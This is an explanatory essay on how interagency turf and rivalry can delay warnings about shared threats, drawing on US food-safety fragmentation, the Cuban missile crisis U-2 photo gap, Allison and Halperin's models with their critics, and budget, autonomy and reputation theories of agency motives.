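# Bureaucratic turf and interagency rivalry in responding to shared threats

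## What is agency turf, and where can it stop a warning?

Bureaucratic turf is the set of tasks and decisions that a government agency regards as its own, whether or not the law gives it sole authority over them. An agency here is any public body with its own staff, budget and assigned work, such as a ministry, a regulator, a police force or a public laboratory. Turf often coincides with jurisdiction, which is what the law empowers the agency to do. But officials may hold legal powers they would happily give away, and they may guard a task that no statute gave them because they have done it for thirty years and think nobody else is competent to do it.

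Interagency rivalry is competition between public bodies for authority, resources or credit over the same matter. It becomes dangerous when they face a shared threat, which is a danger that more than one of them is responsible for, such as an epidemic or a terrorist plot. If officials in one agency see the danger first but another agency has the power to stop it, the first has to warn the second, and rivalry can delay that warning. Agencies also fail to act on warnings for many other reasons, so it is hard to tell how often rivalry is the cause.

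In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs proposed that every bureau tries to stake out, defend and expand a "territory" of policy. Because each bureau's work depends on matters that other bureaus handle, the edges of its territory are unstable and ambiguous, and bureaus keep fighting over them. Downs thought these fights could be reasonable, since an agency has good reason to want control of someone else's decision if that decision, made without coordination, could ruin its plans. He also thought that if nobody outside presses bureaus to coordinate, they may keep the peace by ignoring each other, even where their policies interact. This mutual neglect may matter more for warnings than the open fights do.

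Agencies would presumably clash less if the boundaries between them were clear. Organization theorists use the term "domain consensus" for the expectations that members and outsiders share "about what the organization will and will not do", a definition from Thompson (1967) quoted in *Organizational domains* (2011). Turf is one agency's view of where its boundary lies, and conflict starts where neighbouring agencies see that boundary differently.

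There is no settled definition of a turf war. Herrera, Reuben and Ting (2016), in *Turf Wars*, find some common elements in people's accounts of them. In these accounts, the heads of units see themselves as competing for resources, promotions or publicity, and when an important task comes along they try to shut their rivals out, for instance by withholding crucial information. In the paper's formal model, whoever first holds a task can keep it, hand it over or share it, and a turf war occurs when the holder keeps it although sharing would have been better for society. This definition is usefully stricter than everyday usage. It excludes two agencies whose staff loathe each other but share what they know, as well as an agency that keeps a job it does best alone.

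### Why one threat falls to several bodies

Governments mostly divide work by function, with separate bodies for health, farming and policing, but a single danger can fall under several of them. In the United States the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks foodborne illness, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most foods, and the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, regulates meat, poultry and egg products. At least 30 federal laws and 15 agencies govern the food supply, according to *Food Safety*, a February 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO pointed out in 2017 that different agencies regulate frozen cheese pizza and frozen pizza with meat. In 2024 Salmonella turned up in cucumbers, which FDA regulates, and in charcuterie meats, which FSIS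 regulates. The two outbreaks caused 650 confirmed illnesses in total.

GAO told Congress in 2005 that Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had fragmented food-safety systems too. Fragmentation also extends beyond food safety. The average US law delegates to almost three executive agencies, according to a 2016 count by Farhang and Yaver cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*.

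Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, discuss possible reasons why lawmakers divide authority among agencies. The charitable explanation is that hard problems call for several kinds of expertise, which are spread across different agencies. A less charitable one is that each congressional committee wants the agencies it oversees to get a share of any new authority. Divided responsibility also lets politicians claim credit for what their own agencies did well and blame the ones they do not oversee.

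Compromise can produce the same result. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President disagree about how strict car-emission rules should be and how far to protect established manufacturers. Acting alone, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would set rules stricter than the three could jointly accept, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would set rules that were too lenient. If both agencies must agree, the rules should fall somewhere in between, roughly where the three would have ended up by bargaining among themselves. Freeman and Rossi add that this outcome is not guaranteed.

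Some overlaps are accidents. Congresses decades apart add new duties to old ones, or a court reads an old statute in a new way. In 2007, for example, the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate greenhouse gases, which created a potential overlap with the fuel-economy regulator. Once duties are divided, committees and agencies resist giving up their part, so even an arrangement that nobody designed can last a long time.

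GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that a complex or very large task may need several agencies, but criticises cases where nobody manages how they divide the work. Thirteen federal agencies work against consumer scams without a government-wide strategy. The health department runs one programme that prepares state and local health authorities for emergencies and another that prepares hospitals. It has no formal mechanism for coordinating the two, although such mechanisms existed before 2020. A missing strategy does not prove rivalry, since perhaps nobody had the job of writing one.

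### The four steps of a warning

Meyer, De Franco and Otto set out to explain why policy-makers notice and largely accept some warnings of violent conflict abroad but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. When agencies share a threat, a warning can fail at any of four steps: officials in one agency must notice the danger, they must tell another agency, the people there must believe them, and a body with authority must act.

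An invented example shows how rivalry can disrupt each step. A health department's laboratory tests blood from a cluster of patients with kidney damage and finds an industrial solvent. All the patients drank the same brand of apple juice. The laboratory has no power to take anything off the shelves. A separate food agency licenses juice sellers, and it has quarrelled with the laboratory for years over who should run food testing.

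1. Noticing. The laboratory could test the juice, but last year the food agency complained loudly about outsiders testing "its" products. The director lets the matter drop, and the solvent remains a curiosity in some blood samples.
2. Telling. Suppose instead that the laboratory does test the juice and finds the solvent there. The director knows that the food agency would announce the recall and collect the credit, just when both bodies are asking for the same testing money. She holds the result for three weeks while her staff write it up. This is withholding: not passing on information that another agency needs. It also covers omission, as when a result goes into a database that nobody at the other agency opens.
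3. Believing. The result arrives. The food agency's chemists have heard alarms from this laboratory before, usually around budget time, and they put the letter at the bottom of the pile. This is discounting, which means giving a warning less weight because of who sent it.
4. Acting. The food agency's own tests eventually agree. But the juice is imported, and the customs service controls the warehouse. Each wants to be the lead agency, the body that law or an executive directive puts in charge of a response, and the recall waits until a minister picks one.

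One broken step is enough to stop a warning. The remedy depends on which step broke, because getting a laboratory to release withheld results will not help if chemists do not read them.

In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) call for a clearer distinction between signs or indications and actual warnings, and argue that research on unheeded warnings relies too heavily on political will. A solvent reading in a blood sample is a sign. It becomes a warning when somebody tells the food agency what the danger is and why it should act. So when critics accuse officials of ignoring a warning, it is worth checking whether anyone gave them one.

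### Other reasons for the same delay

The juice might stay on the shelves just as long even without the quarrel. A privacy statute may forbid the laboratory to hand over patient records. The law may not make clear whether the food agency or the customs service is responsible for imported concentrate. The food agency may have only two inspectors for the whole region, both busy with a dairy. Its chemists may think that six blood samples and one bottle prove very little, and they would think so whoever had sent them. Or a minister may have ordered everyone to keep quiet until the government signs a trade deal with the exporting country.

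Real food regulators work under several of these limits at once. States do not have to report foodborne illness to CDC, and CDC has no authority to make them. It can help with an outbreak inside a state only if the state invites it. Before a state has a case to report, a sick person has to see a doctor, the doctor has to take a sample, and a laboratory has to identify the organism and notify the health department. CDC has estimated that foodborne Salmonella causes 29 illnesses for every case that laboratory testing detects.

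Many missed warnings seem to have nothing to do with turf. CDC officials told GAO they believed that states generally report what they have, and that some cases go uninvestigated because state or local authorities lack resources. An agency with too few investigators can also miss a warning, even if it works well with other agencies. FDA had 432 investigators in July 2024 for about 200,000 food facilities at home and abroad, and between 2018 and 2023 it averaged 917 foreign inspections a year against a target of 19,200.

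*When Coordination Occurs*, a handbook chapter on cooperation between agencies, also treats turf as one of several obstacles. Coordination takes time and money, and agencies worry about who will bear the cost when one partner has more capacity than another. They also worry about losing autonomy, the freedom to decide how to do their work without interference from other bodies.

The explanations overlap. Two US regulators, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, fought each other in federal court over which had jurisdiction to enforce market-manipulation laws. Their dispute prompted the Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction*. It probably involved both unclear authority and rivalry, because an ambiguous statute gives competing agencies something to compete over. The ambiguity may itself be left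 over from an earlier fight between congressional committees. A legal barrier can also be real and still serve as an excuse for someone who did not want to share anyway.

### How to tell rivalry from the rest

Four questions help analyze a documented case: who knew what and when, who had the power to act, what reason officials gave at the time, and what ended the delay.

A timeline of who knew what shows which step failed. If the laboratory's letter never reached the food agency, the chemists' low opinion of the laboratory does not explain the failure. Asking whether each body had the power to act helps avoid blaming those that did not, though their staff might still have pressed the warning harder. Even lawyers can find that question hard to answer when two levels of government share enforcement, as state and federal regulators did over lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan.

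Reasons officials gave at the time are better evidence than reasons they gave later to a commission, but they still need checking. Few officials will write in a memo that they want the credit when they can cite a law that forbids sharing. One test is how the same officials treated other agencies. If a laboratory cited privacy law to withhold records from one agency but readily sent similar records to the police, the law was probably not the real reason.

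The event that ended the delay is often the most informative of the four. If the agencies acted once the law changed or new inspectors arrived, then law or staffing was a good part of the problem. If better test results ended the delay, that suggests honest disagreement, while a change of minister suggests political orders. If the only change was that a superior told two agencies to talk to each other, or a newspaper printed the result, rivalry becomes more plausible, though plain inertia would also fit.

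Hindsight distorts how people judge the handling of a warning. After a disaster, it is easy to see which report mattered, but the official who received it also received many others, most of which came to nothing. A request for a second test that was reasonable at the time can look like obstruction a year later. By June 2020, a few months into the coronavirus pandemic, critics were accusing American and British leaders of recklessly ignoring warnings and Chinese officials of suppressing them. PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) called for future inquiries to look for lessons as well as culprits, and argued that the experts who give warnings also needed to do better.

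Inquiries that look for someone to blame can also distort the account of what went wrong. Freeman and Rossi recall that critics faulted poor coordination among federal agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010. The criticism may have been justified each time, but it also suits the politicians who divided authority among the agencies in the first place. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* notes that official alerts in general shift some responsibility onto recipients, who may come to see them as a way of deflecting blame. An agency that sent a memo, however vague, can later cite it in its own defense, so its claim that a rival would not listen deserves some suspicion. There is also a selection problem, because inquiries follow disasters and leave out the cases where two rival agencies shared a test result promptly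 and the juice came off the shelves.

An inquiry may also record a legal difficulty where there was really a grudge, because someone who withheld a result to keep the credit is unlikely to admit it under oath. Herrera and colleagues tested their model in a laboratory partly because turf wars are difficult to observe in the field. Even when a disaster involves two agencies on bad terms, establishing that rivalry caused the delay takes a document or a witness connecting the bad terms to specific information that somebody withheld or a specific decision that somebody put off.

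## How do Allison, Halperin and their critics explain what governments do?

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments were close to war. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) used the crisis to compare three ways of explaining what a government does. Most analysts, he argued, explain foreign policy as though a nation were one person with a plan, often without noticing. His two alternatives explain it through the organizations inside the government and the officials who run them. He expanded the argument in a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*.

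Allison compares government action to a chess game shown on a screen that does not reveal who is moving the pieces. An observer would first assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, the observer might suspect that a loose alliance of organizations is each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or that several players are bargaining over every move. Bargaining might explain, for example, why a rook makes a move that loses its side a knight for no gain but leaves the rook as chief guardian of that part of the board.

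### Three models of one government

Analysts who use the rational actor model treat an act as a nation's choice and look for a goal that would make it sensible. For example, some noticed that the Soviets were sending more and costlier missiles to Cuba than the island's defence required, and concluded that the Soviets wanted to narrow America's lead in nuclear weapons. Analysts make predictions by assuming that a government will pick the option that best serves its goals, so it is less likely to pick an option if the drawbacks increase.

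In the organizational process model, what a government does is the output of large organizations following their routines. A president heads these organizations but can mostly choose only among things they already know how to do. Allison expected an organization's behaviour tomorrow to differ only slightly from its behaviour today. When President Kennedy's advisers asked about a limited air strike on the missile sites, Air Force planners started from an existing plan for massive action against Cuba. They proposed an attack that also covered storage depots, airports and the artillery opposite the American naval base at Guantánamo. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to call for extensive bombing. In the second week of the crisis, a closer look showed that moving them would take six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade.

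The bureaucratic politics model, which Allison called governmental politics in the book, explains government action as the result of bargaining among individual officials, whose positions reflect the interests of their agencies. The outcome often differs from what any of them wanted. To predict it, an analyst needs to know who takes part, what each of them wants, and how much power and skill each can use.

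This model is associated with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". Officials tend to adopt "positions linked to their organizational or bureaucratic positions", according to the National War College's *Theories and Models of Decision-Making*. The saying is usually called Miles's law, after Rufus Miles, a US budget official. One of his examiners, a harsh critic of an agency, took a job there, and Miles correctly predicted that he would soon be defending it. Allison thought the rule highly reliable for budgets and equipment purchases but did not claim that it works everywhere, which leaves open how well it works in a crisis.

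### What Halperin added

Morton Halperin had worked in the Pentagon and on the White House's National Security Council staff. In *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), he and Allison merged the two models that explain policy by what happens inside government. They treated organizations as players in the bargaining, and argued that organizational routines limited what the bargainers could get done. They also separated bargaining over a decision from bargaining over how to carry it out, since an official who opposed a decision unsuccessfully can still prevail during implementation.

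Halperin's book *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) is more useful on turf. Its central idea is an organization's "essence", which is its dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. For Air Force officers of the time, the essence was flying combat aircraft, especially bombers that could reach the Soviet Union, and did not include transporting Army troops. Halperin expected an organization to fight hardest for tasks close to its essence, to be indifferent to many others, and sometimes to try to get rid of a task that draws money and people away from the work it values. In William Niskanen's budget-maximising model, by contrast, an agency's single goal is a perpetually increasing budget, according to Gill's summary in *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction*.

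The American military services call disputes over who does what "roles and missions" disputes. If Halperin is right, these will be fiercest when two services see the same task as part of their essence. The mutual neglect that Downs described seems more likely when no organization sees a task as part of its essence.

Halperin also described how officials manage what their leaders know. They report the facts that support their case and omit others, ask for studies from people who will reach the conclusion they want, and may try to keep dissenting experts out of the president's office. They can do all this without lying, and may sincerely believe that the facts they omit are unimportant. Such withholding is hard to prove afterwards because each report may be accurate.

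### The gap in the photographs of western Cuba

On October 14, 1962, a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, found the missiles in western Cuba, an area that had not been photographed for 45 days. Allison was interested in the last ten of those days. By his account, officials decided on October 4 to send a special flight over the west of the island. The Defense Department then argued that a uniformed Air Force officer should fly it, since the Soviets might shoot the plane down. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) replied that this was an intelligence operation and therefore its job, and that its U-2s were better at avoiding anti-aircraft missiles. The dispute lasted five days, while the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones. The Air Force won the mission, but its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's version of the plane.

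The dispute stemmed from a much older one over who owned U-2 intelligence. Allison called the delay a "failure" in one sense, but he also thought it nearly inevitable, because many jobs do not fit neatly into one jurisdiction and "vigorous organizations are imperialistic". His account became a well-known example of rivalry delaying a warning.

Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, used recently declassified records to give a different account. It begins on August 29, when a U-2 photographed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba, the same type that had brought down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. The next day an Air Force U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace for nine minutes. On September 9 a U-2 flown by a Taiwan-based pilot went down over mainland China.

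On September 10 McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, asked the interagency committee that set the U-2's targets how important flights over Cuban soil were, how much the intelligence would suffer if the planes stayed offshore, and whether anyone planning the missions might want to provoke an incident. He gave the committee half an hour to answer. That afternoon he cancelled the remaining September overflight, and in the evening Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued at a meeting in Bundy's office that losing another plane would cause an uproar at home and abroad. The group replaced the cancelled flight with four cautious ones. Two would stay over international waters and two would briefly cross central and eastern Cuba, leaving the west uncovered.

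Recognisable missile equipment reached the area of San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on September 17 and 18. Holland takes this as the earliest that a U-2 could have found it. Analysts identified the missiles on October 15. So more than two weeks of the avoidable delay had passed by October 4, before the quarrel in Allison's account began.

Holland's account of the last ten days also differs. At the October 4 meeting, John McCone, the CIA director, demanded an end to the restrictions, but the State Department won time to study alternatives to the U-2, and the meeting ended without approval for a flight. Kennedy approved a single quick pass over western Cuba after a second meeting, on October 9. Bad weather forecasts and training the Air Force pilot took up the next five days, and the records do not show how many days of delay the training alone would have caused.

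The change of pilot may not have been simply a turf victory either. Holland, citing a CIA history, attributes it to the White House, which wanted to be able to deny that it was spying if the plane went down. A cover story about a regular Air Force pilot seemed slightly more believable. Air Force Magazine (2005) likewise reported that Kennedy did not want another Powers affair with a CIA plane. The Air Force may well have wanted the mission for its own reasons, but the president had reason to accept its argument anyway.

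Some evidence from the time supports Holland. In *Memorandum for Mr. McCone from H. Knoche*, written on October 28, 1962, with the crisis still under way, Knoche (1962) traced the September meeting to the Soviet protest about the stray flight and to the discovery of the anti-aircraft missiles. But the memorandum is a CIA document and Holland published in the CIA's journal, so the agency's side is better represented than Rusk's. The State Department did little to correct this. When the CIA reconstructed the events in 1963, a senior State official objected that recording who had taken which position would serve no useful purpose.

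Mistrust between agencies did have a smaller effect on how one warning was handled. In September a Cuban agent reported secret work, apparently on missiles, in the mountains near San Cristóbal. CIA officers would normally have sent such a report straight to the committee that set U-2 targets. Sam Halpern, one of those officers, told Holland he feared others would dismiss it as the product of a politicised or unreliable CIA. His unit therefore briefed a colonel from the young Defense Intelligence Agency and let him request the flight, although his agency would then get the credit. Halpern was recalling events from four decades earlier, but the story runs against the CIA's interest in taking credit, which makes it somewhat easier to believe.

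### The gap through each model

An analyst using the rational actor model would see a government weighing photographs against the risk of losing a plane. One CIA analysis put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at 1 in 6, probably for a longer flight than the one Kennedy approved. A formal intelligence estimate of September 19 had concluded that the Soviets would not put offensive missiles on the island. Given those beliefs, the caution was reasonable. But a single decision-maker would have known that it had stopped looking at western Cuba, and McCone did not know this. He was on his honeymoon in France when the restrictions came in, the cables to him did not mention them, and he grasped their extent only after he returned on September 24.

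This model can work better if it includes the Soviets. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, describe inspection as a game. If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets prefer to keep their missiles at home. If the Soviets do that, the Americans would rather save the cost of close inspection. But once inspection is lax, the Soviets want to send missiles, and then the Americans want to inspect closely again. Because no fixed pair of choices is stable, the only equilibrium is for each side to choose at random, with set probabilities. A fully rational American government could therefore still sometimes be inspecting too loosely when the missiles arrived.

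Routines, rather than rivalry, explain why four approved U-2 flights took almost four weeks. The CIA called off a mission if forecasters expected more than 25 per cent cloud cover, and it was hurricane season. Kennedy also insisted that the CIA complete the flights he had approved before it asked for new ones. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they made a cautious schedule very slow. Reports from human sources were also slow, for reasons unrelated to rivalry. A CIA agent saw the rear of a large missile on September 12, but a report of that kind usually took 9 to 12 days to reach Washington.

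The September meeting fits the bureaucratic politics model fairly well. Marshall Carter, standing in for McCone, wanted to restore the cancelled overflight and hoped to add a third. Rusk wanted to keep the planes offshore. They ended up with four short flights, which neither had proposed at the start. Carter lacked McCone's standing, and the technical experts fell silent once cabinet members began drawing flight paths. At the October 4 meeting, officials argued heatedly about whether anyone had restricted the flights. No written order restricted them. The CIA had stopped asking for flights over the west because it had learned that the White House would refuse them, so Bundy could later say that the president had approved every request.

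### How much do the president and his advisers' seats explain?

Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) objects that accounts of this kind overlook the president, who appoints the main officials, decides whom to listen to, and can overrule them when he cares enough. Krasner argues that agencies have room to make policy only where the president is not paying attention, and that what the president pays attention to depends on his own values. He also thought the theory bad for democracy, because it lets leaders blame the bureaucracy for their own choices and leaves voters unsure whom to hold responsible.

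The U-2 case gives Krasner a good deal of support. Kennedy approved the restricted schedule on September 11. On October 16, after seeing the photographs, he authorised unlimited flights, and no dispute between agencies stopped him. The uncertainty over who had restricted the flights also shows how a president can escape responsibility for a decision that his aides made on his behalf.

Robert Art argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and American Foreign Policy* (1973) that the theory gives too little weight to domestic politics and to the outlook that senior officials share from earlier experience. He thought that allowing for both would require so many qualifications that the theory would explain little. Bundy had no department to defend. He and Rusk were cautious in part because they remembered the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when they thought the CIA and the Pentagon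 had trapped Kennedy. Congressional elections were also due in November. Rusk's caution fits his position at the State Department. But Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, pressed for the flights to continue before he gave way, and it is hard to see what the Justice Department stood to gain.

David Welch tested the saying about seats more systematically in *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992). He reasoned that if the saying explains behaviour, officials' preferences should match their posts, and their influence should also depend on those posts. He found the evidence for such links weak, including in the missile crisis from which the theory had grown. The military chiefs favoured an attack, as their posts would suggest. But Robert McNamara, who ran the Defense Department, was an early supporter of the blockade, while Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon leaned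 towards an air strike. Several advisers changed their minds within days while holding the same posts.

Edward Rhodes tested the theory in the US Navy, where it ought to succeed. The Navy has three powerful communities, aviators, submariners and surface-ship officers, and its top admiral comes from one of them. *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994) found that spending on ships and aircraft generally did not shift towards the top admiral's own community. Shared ideas about what a future naval war would look like explained the Navy's choices better. This result damages the theory because Allison had thought that officials' jobs would predict their positions most reliably on budgets and equipment. It does not show that the communities stopped competing, since the others, or Congress, may block an admiral who wants to favour his own. A test of spending inside one service also cannot show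 whether two separate agencies share urgent information.

### Are the models clear enough to test?

Bendor and Hammond's more basic complaint was that it is often hard to tell what the models assume. They sorted models of policy-making by how many decision-makers there are, whether they share the same goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. Allison's organizational process and bureaucratic politics models can both fall into the same category, in which many imperfectly rational people have different goals and incomplete information. Allison presented the U-2 quarrel, for example, as part of the organizational process model, but two agencies arguing over a mission looks at least as much like bargaining. Bendor and Hammond therefore thought Allison and Halperin were probably wrong to merge the two models before anyone had made clear what each one assumed.

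They also denied that simple routines lead to simple, predictable behaviour. Suppose an agency's decision each year, *x*, depends only on last year's decision, through the rule *x*(next year) = 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*). Starting from 0.4, the next values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the series never settles down. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows that an agency following a fixed rule need not behave the same way from year to year. A simple rule can also produce surprises when it reacts to something that varies, as the cloud-cover rule did in the hurricane season.

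Finally, they disputed the impression many readers took from *Essence of Decision* that the missile crisis had discredited the rational actor model. Allison left uncertainty out of his version of the model, gave little attention to how the other side would respond, and often looked for just one goal behind an act. These flaws made his version so weak that it was bound to do badly against the rival models.

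### What still holds

The claim that officials' posts affect what they tell their leaders has better support than the stronger claim that posts determine what officials want, which has not held up well. Robert Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022) used automated text analysis and close reading to study more than 5,000 US government documents from Cold War crises. It found that advisers in different posts supplied different information. Diplomats, for example, concentrated on the adversary's politics and intentions, while defence officials concentrated on its military strength. Schub attributes this to a division of labour, in which busy leaders rely on advisers whose staffs are good at collecting different kinds of information. A president who hears mainly from one department can therefore get a lopsided picture even if nobody hides facts for gain. However, counting the topics in documents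 cannot show what advisers chose to leave out.

Krasner's objection is also weaker at lower levels of government. He accepted that agencies gain influence when a president is not paying attention, and most warnings begin as a laboratory result or an agent's report that no leader has yet seen. Whether officials pass such a warning on depends largely on the routines and interests of their offices. Halperin's ideas are most useful at this stage, for asking whether a task is close to an agency's essence and what its officials would lose by passing the information on. The answers identify only a motive, however. In the U-2 case, the CIA and the Air Force both had a motive to fight over the mission, but the longest part of the delay came from the White House and the State Department.

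## What do agencies protect: budget, autonomy or reputation?

What officials would lose by acting on a warning depends on what they are trying to protect. Some scholars think this is mainly their budgets, others their autonomy, and a more recent group their reputations. These aims overlap, because a respected agency usually finds it easier to get money and resist interference. But they lead to different expectations about how agencies will behave when someone has to deal with a new threat.

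### Budgets

The economist William Niskanen gave the budget account its best-known form in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Miller and Moe (1983) restate his model before criticising it in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*. In the model, a bureau is the only supplier of a service. Its head knows how much the legislature would pay for each amount of the service, but legislators do not know what the service costs. The head can therefore ask for the most they would pay, as long as this covers the cost of what the bureau has promised.

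A legislature might be willing to pay up to 100Q − Q² for Q food inspections that cost 60 each. The value of one more inspection, about 100 − 2Q, falls as Q grows and equals its cost at the efficient output of 20. Those 20 inspections are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, for a net gain of 400. But a bureau head who wants the largest possible budget will add inspections until the legislature's maximum payment only just covers their cost. This happens at 40 inspections, twice the efficient output, where value and cost are both 2,400 and the net gain is zero. Fifty inspections would bring in a larger budget of 2,500 but would cost 3,000.

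If each inspection cost only 30, the bureau would provide 50 of them. It would receive 2,500, spend 1,500 on the work, and have 1,000 left for staff it did not need.

Miller and Moe found the legislature in this model very odd, because it tells the bureau the most it would pay and then lets the bureau choose. Niskanen's defence was that enthusiasts for a service sit on the committee that oversees it and present the full legislature with a budget it can only accept or reject. But then the committee holds the power, and legislators are at least as much to blame as the bureau. Studies of budgeting had also found that appropriations committees tended to be frugal.

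In Miller and Moe's version, a committee that represents the whole legislature pays a flat price per unit and decides how many to buy. In the inspection example, the bureau cannot accept less than 60 per inspection. If the committee hides its demand and asks for the bureau's price first, the bureau's best reply is 60, and the committee buys 20. If the committee reveals its demand first, the bureau would like to quote 50, the price that brings in the most money, but it would lose 10 on every inspection. So it quotes 60, and the committee again buys 20. The bureau wants money as much as it does in Niskanen's model, yet output is efficient in both cases.

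The order matters more when each inspection costs 30. A bureau that knows the committee's demand can quote a price of 50 per inspection, and the committee buys 25 inspections when 35 would be efficient. In this case, a bureau that wants the largest budget provides too few inspections, whereas Niskanen predicted too many.

If officials care mainly about budgets, we would expect several agencies to claim responsibility for a new threat, describe it as serious and refuse to give it up. Legislators would have trouble checking these claims. Gill notes, for example, that members of Congress can easily find out what a tank costs but have to ask the Defense Department how much security it adds. Gill's survey also describes a model by Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen in which legislators monitor agencies and punish deception, and cautious officials exaggerate less. Wanting larger budgets need not make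 agencies rivals. In Mackay and Weaver's model, two agencies that supply substitutes always gain from merging and often gain from colluding.

Officials may also gain little personally from a larger budget. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials do much of the work of fighting for money, while the benefits are spread thinly across the agency or go to contractors, claimants and other public bodies. He expected them to pursue "bureau-shaping" instead, trying to turn their office into a small, prestigious one that advises ministers and handing routine work and its budget to somebody else. In a 1989 study of US federal pay, Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found at most a weak link between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries. Growth may still bring prestige or safer jobs, which pay data don't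 measure.

The budget account is more convincing where an agency's income depends directly on whom it supervises, as it did at the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator funded by fees from the institutions it oversaw. It is harder to reconcile with agencies that try to give up funding. The Department of Agriculture once tried to get rid of the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

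### Autonomy

The food stamp case comes from *Bureaucracy* (1989) by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. In *The Investigators* (1978), his study of federal detectives, he had already argued that public executives want autonomy more than large budgets, new powers or extra staff (quoted in The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co*). *Bureaucracy* describes how executives defend that autonomy. They look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight anyone who tries to take over theirs, and are wary of joint ventures. They also avoid tasks that differ much from their main mission or that would divide the people they serve.

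His best-known example is J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972 and did not want drug cases. One reason, mentioned in Kirkus Reviews' *The Investigators*, was to keep his agents away from the temptation of drug dealers' bribes. Another, given in the policy consultant davekasten's review of *Bureaucracy*, was that agents could solve a kidnapping, but nobody could "solve" drug trafficking. In 1973 Time's *The Fight Over the Future of the FBI* described the bureau's jurisdiction as covering nearly every federal crime except narcotics and tax violations.

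After the Second World War, Hoover tried to extend his bureau's reach by proposing a worldwide intelligence service, which the Truman administration rejected. A theory in which officials always want more work, or always want less, cannot explain both this proposal and his avoidance of the other task. Wilson's account does better because in it, whether officials want work depends on the task.

In January 1982, almost ten years after Hoover's death, Attorney General William French Smith gave the FBI jurisdiction over drug offences alongside the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The head of the DEA would now report to the director of the FBI. According to the DEA's own history, DEA (2026), the number of federal agents available for drug work rose from 1,900 to almost 10,000. The change came through an order from above, which suggests that the FBI's earlier refusal owed a good deal to choice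 and not only to a lack of staff.

Sharing the work was difficult for other reasons too. GAO reported in 1982 on joint FBI and DEA task forces that predated the change. An internal FBI evaluation had judged formal joint operations ineffective because the two agencies investigated in different ways and their staff disagreed, although the Los Angeles task force did well. Rivalry could explain the disagreements, but detectives who arrive after a crime and undercover agents who arrange drug purchases might well disagree without it. *Why Inter-Agency Operations Break Down* (Foley, 2016) makes a similar case about US counterterrorism, giving more weight to divided institutions and informal routines than to bureaucratic politics.

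Some of Wilson's other examples show that a task can be unattractive even when it helps people and brings in money. Staff at the Social Security Administration were proud of getting pension cheques out on time, and they cheered when their offices began opening on evenings and weekends. Then Congress made them responsible for disability benefits, and they had to decide which applicants were really disabled. Deadlines slipped and morale collapsed. Inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, preferred writing up clear but minor safety violations to writing up health hazards that were more serious but harder to measure.

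The inspectors' preference is worrying for anyone trying to warn an agency about a new danger. New dangers are often hard to measure at first, and acting on them may anger an industry or require another agency's consent. If officials care most about autonomy, we would expect them to avoid such dangers and compete for threats that are close to their main mission (Halperin's "essence") and that they can handle alone. As a result, several agencies claim an attractive task, and the response may be delayed while they argue. If the task is unattractive, each agency can tell the person with the warning to try another.

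Agencies that fight over a job and agencies that avoid it both look inactive from outside, but the remedies differ. A minister can end a fight by choosing a lead agency. This is less likely to help when no agency wants the job, because reluctant officials can accept it on paper and assign only two junior people to it. To address this problem, the policy consultant who reviewed Wilson's book suggested that governments may need new agencies for new threats, staffed by people who want the work.

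Wilson's account is easy to abuse because a researcher can look back and describe any task an agency fought for as part of its mission and any task it refused as a threat to its independence. To test the account, the researcher has to establish what officials thought their mission was before the new task arose.

### Reputation

Wilson thought that an agency becomes autonomous by winning so much goodwill and prestige that attacking it would hurt its critics. Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, focused his work on that process. He defines an organization's reputation as a set of beliefs that its various audiences hold about its unique abilities, roles and obligations. For the FDA, the subject of his book *Reputation and Power* (2010), those audiences include doctors, scientists, patients, drug companies and Congress.

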